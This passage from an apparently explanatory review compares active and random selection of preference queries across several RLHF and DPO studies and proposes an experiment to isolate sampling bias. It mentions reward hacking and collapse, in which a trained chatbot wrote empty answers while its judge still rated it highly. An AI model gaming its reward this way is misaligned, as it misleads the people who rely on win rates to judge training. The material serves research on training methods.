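| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

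Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of the five tasks. (The paper's discussion says all five, but the traffic result contradicts this.) Disagreement measured with dropout beat random queries only on the small maze, and information gain measured with dropout did worse than random on every task. The selection formulas were the same for ensembles and dropout, so the dropout results suggest poor uncertainty estimates more than a general fault in choosing informative queries.

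The traffic task needs another explanation, because all four active rules scored lower than random queries there. In this task, the program directs cars at a highway merge to keep traffic flowing. The reported scale makes the gap look larger than it is. In the task's own units, an untrained policy already scores 117 and one trained on the true reward scores 160. Random queries reached about 165 in those units, and the active rules reached 153 to 157. With three runs each, luck could account for some of the gap.

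Sampling bias is possible on the traffic task, but the results don't show it. The reward model has to score every moment in the recording, so randomly chosen segments are representative, while actively chosen ones generally aren't. Sampling bias would make the reward model less accurate, but the final score is an unreliable measure of accuracy, because a score above 100 means the learned reward trained a better policy than the true reward did.

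In *Uni-RLHF*, a later paper on similar tasks, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) describe random selection as the most common baseline and cite earlier evidence that it can compete with active selection in many environments.

### Where random selection won in chatbot training

Oh and colleagues tested DPO on fresh chatbot answers, using four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges were three open reward models (one weak, one strong and one trained for safety) and three versions of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the training pairs also measured how often the trained chatbot won comparisons against its starting version.

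The active rule first picks the prompts on which the chatbot's answers have the highest entropy, then picks from those the answer pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO implies. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and the active rule in 10. Random selection had the higher average in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges.

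| Task | Judge | Model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

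The active rule also took 20.2 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle against 9.

Active selection did better at preventing collapse, in which a chatbot gets worse at ordinary tasks while its win rate stays high. In one collapsed run, a Gemma model wrote empty answers to all 16 sample prompts by step 500, yet its judge still preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues tested for collapse on seven standard benchmarks. When Gemma trained on the harmlessness prompts with the safety judge, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random selection and barely changed under active selection. With the weak judge, it fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 points under active selection. Llama showed a similar contrast with the weak judge on the same prompts.

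Active selection didn't prevent large losses in every setting. On the instruction prompts with the weak judge, Llama lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. With the strong judge, Qwen3 and Gemma each lost more than nine points under both methods. Of all 27 combinations, six had an average loss of more than nine points under random selection, and three did under active selection.

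These averages depend on very few runs. Gemma's loss of 9.6 points with the safety judge has a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs, about what would result if one run lost 28 points and the other two stayed level. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings. This is plausible, but one more or one fewer collapsed run would change the comparison.

They give two reasons why the active rule had no consistent advantage. First, the chatbot writes the candidates itself, so the pool already resembles the answers it will give in use. Second, pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs, so training on preferences mainly adjusts its style, and a broad random sample is enough for that. Both reasons fit the many near-equal results, and neither involves sampling bias. But neither can explain why the active rule did clearly worse with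 GPT-5 judges, where Qwen2.5-7B ended up no better than its starting version on the instruction prompts in two of three cases.

Near-ties are an unlikely cause of those losses, because the rule picks pairs whose answers the chatbot scores far apart. But picking such pairs could waste labels, because the chatbot learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly. When the preferred answer already leads by 2 in implied reward, DPO weights the pair only about a quarter as heavily as one whose answers are tied.

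Sampling bias is possible here too, because the entropy step changes the mix of prompts while random selection keeps the pool's mix. Oh and colleagues' formula for entropy averages $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over whole answers without dividing by length. A 200-word answer usually has a much lower probability than a 20-word one, so the rule would tend to favour prompts that call for long answers. If so, a chatbot trained on them could do worse on short questions. Checking this would require separate win rates for short and long prompts.

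### Two good answers teach less than a good one and a bad one

Melikidze and colleagues found larger differences between rules, and their design makes the cause easier to identify. Every rule received the same prompts and candidate answers, and the rules differed only in which two answers they selected for comparison. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a chatbot's average score on four benchmarks and a separate reward model's score on RewardBench 2. They treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as noise, based on how much their pipeline's results vary.

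| Rule | Answers it compares | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Two that each look best in a random draw from the posterior | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe favourite and its closest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| InfoMax | The two whose comparison is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The best in one draw and the worst in another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
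| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

DTS, MaxMinLCB and InfoMax come from research on dueling bandits, where an algorithm searches for good options by comparing two at a time. The algorithm is usually penalized for comparing poor options, so it soon compares only strong ones. DTS and MaxMinLCB successfully identified high-quality answers and paired them with each other, but the resulting data trained a worse chatbot than random pairs did.

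The comparison between DTS and DRTS comes close to a controlled experiment, because both use the same reward model and the same kind of random draw from its posterior. DRTS just takes the worst answer in one of the draws instead of the best. If three answers have scores of 9, 8 and 3, DTS tends to compare the 9 with the 8, and DRTS the 9 with the 3. This change raised the chatbot's gain from 0.023 to 0.127. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better chatbot than training on 60,000 random pairs.

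DTS probably did poorly because the responses in the pairs it chose were too similar in quality, and probably also because such close pairs get less reliable labels. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that near-ties trained worse chatbots than random pairs. Poor uncertainty estimates can't be the main reason, since DRTS did well with the same method of estimating uncertainty. Redundant prompts can't be the reason either, because each rule chose one pair for every prompt.

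Sampling bias is an unlikely explanation for the chatbot results. All the rules kept the pool's mix of prompts, and the best ones, DRTS and DeltaUCB, also moved the sample away from random pairs, but towards large gaps. If an unrepresentative mix of pairs were harmful in itself, these two rules should have suffered as well. The result also depends on the training method. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, DTS and random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, though only with large datasets.

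InfoMax's poor chatbot result fits the explanation less well, because the rule ignores predicted quality and so shouldn't favor pairs of two strong answers. Its reward model did slightly better than one trained on random pairs, but the difference is within the noise.

Sampling bias is a more credible cause of the poor reward models that DTS and MaxMinLCB produced. A reward model trained mostly on pairs of strong answers has few examples from which to learn to recognise weak ones, which the benchmark may require. The fixed pairing of a large and a small Qwen model, which worked well for DPO but not for reward models, supports this explanation. Melikidze and colleagues attributed its reward model gain of only 0.100 to a lack of diversity, since a reward model trained on answers from two models has to extrapolate to answers from others. However, this pairing is fixed rather than actively selected,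 and they didn't test whether adding some weak answers back to the DTS data would improve the reward model.

### Three runs are too few

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared prompts selected by disagreement with a random sample of the same size. They trained a small Qwen model with DPO for three rounds, using the average score of an ensemble of judges for the labels, and measured the outcome with a judge outside the ensemble. Selecting by disagreement scored higher in all three pairs of runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

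That interval is compatible with a useful gain, no effect or a loss, so it doesn't show that active selection did worse than random selection, and there is no shortfall to attribute to sampling bias. Afrin and Shihab say the test can't establish that the two are equivalent either.

Disagreement misses the errors that all the judges share, and their theory shows how much this can matter. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, and their scores are on a common scale. The variance of the error in their average score and their expected disagreement are

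$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

In one of their tests, averaging four reward models from three families reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. With $\sigma^2=1$, the error of the average then has a variance of 0.67, and the disagreement among the models is 0.33. A rule that selects queries by disagreement therefore targets the smaller part of the error, which averaging already reduces. In this pilot, the same average also supplied the labels, so more queries couldn't correct mistakes all the judges shared.

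### An experiment that would isolate sampling bias

None of these comparisons includes an arm that restores the target mix, so none can show directly that sampling bias caused a loss. An engineer could run the missing test on a large dataset that already has labels, hiding each label until a rule asks for it. Every arm would use the same pool, the same starting labels and a budget of 5,000 answers:

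1. The random arm draws its queries uniformly.
2. The active arm picks queries by ensemble disagreement, with enough randomness that every candidate has a known chance of selection.
3. The reweighted arm trains on exactly the same answers as the active arm, but with importance weights.
4. The difficulty-matched arm copies the active arm's share of near-ties and clear winners but ignores disagreement. For each query in the active arm, it draws a random one that a separate reward model rates as equally close.

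The engineer tests all four arms on the same random sample of comparisons from the target cases, set aside before any selection begins. The results should include accuracy for each kind of case, because sampling bias would cause errors in the kinds that selection undersampled.

The reweighted arm could fail even if sampling bias is the cause, because a flexible network may ignore the weights. It is safer to discard answers until the mix matches the target. In the earlier table of four kinds of comparison, the engineer would keep all the answers on ordinary prompts with a clear winner, a quarter on ordinary near-ties, a third on unusual prompts with a clear winner, and a twelfth on unusual near-ties. That leaves 2,000 of the 5,000 answers, in the target proportions. The fair comparison is with 2,000 answers drawn at random from the active arm, which keep the skewed mix.

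Balancing the sample also removes many near-ties, so it could help just because the remaining labels are less noisy. The engineer can rule this out by repeating the test with a simulated judge that outputs its exact probability of preferring each response instead of a single choice. The labels then contain no random noise, so if balancing still helps, that is good evidence of sampling bias.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
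|---|---|
| Balancing the active sample helps, even with noise-free answers | Sampling bias |
| Balancing helps only when the answers are noisy | Too many noisy near-ties |
| The difficulty-matched arm matches the random arm, but the active arm does worse and balancing doesn't help | Poor uncertainty estimates or redundant batches |
| All the arms do equally well | A pool on which random selection is already good enough |

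To find out whether poor uncertainty estimates or redundant batches made the active arm do worse than random selection, the engineer can let it pick one query at a time. If it then no longer does worse, redundancy was the problem. If the goal is a better chatbot and not only an accurate reward model, another arm should match the active arm's quality gaps, because these mattered so much in Melikidze and colleagues' results.

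The test also needs more runs than most of these studies used. In Afrin and Shihab's pilot, the difference between the arms had a standard deviation of about 0.019 across pairs of runs. If that is typical, an engineer would need about 30 pairs of runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01.
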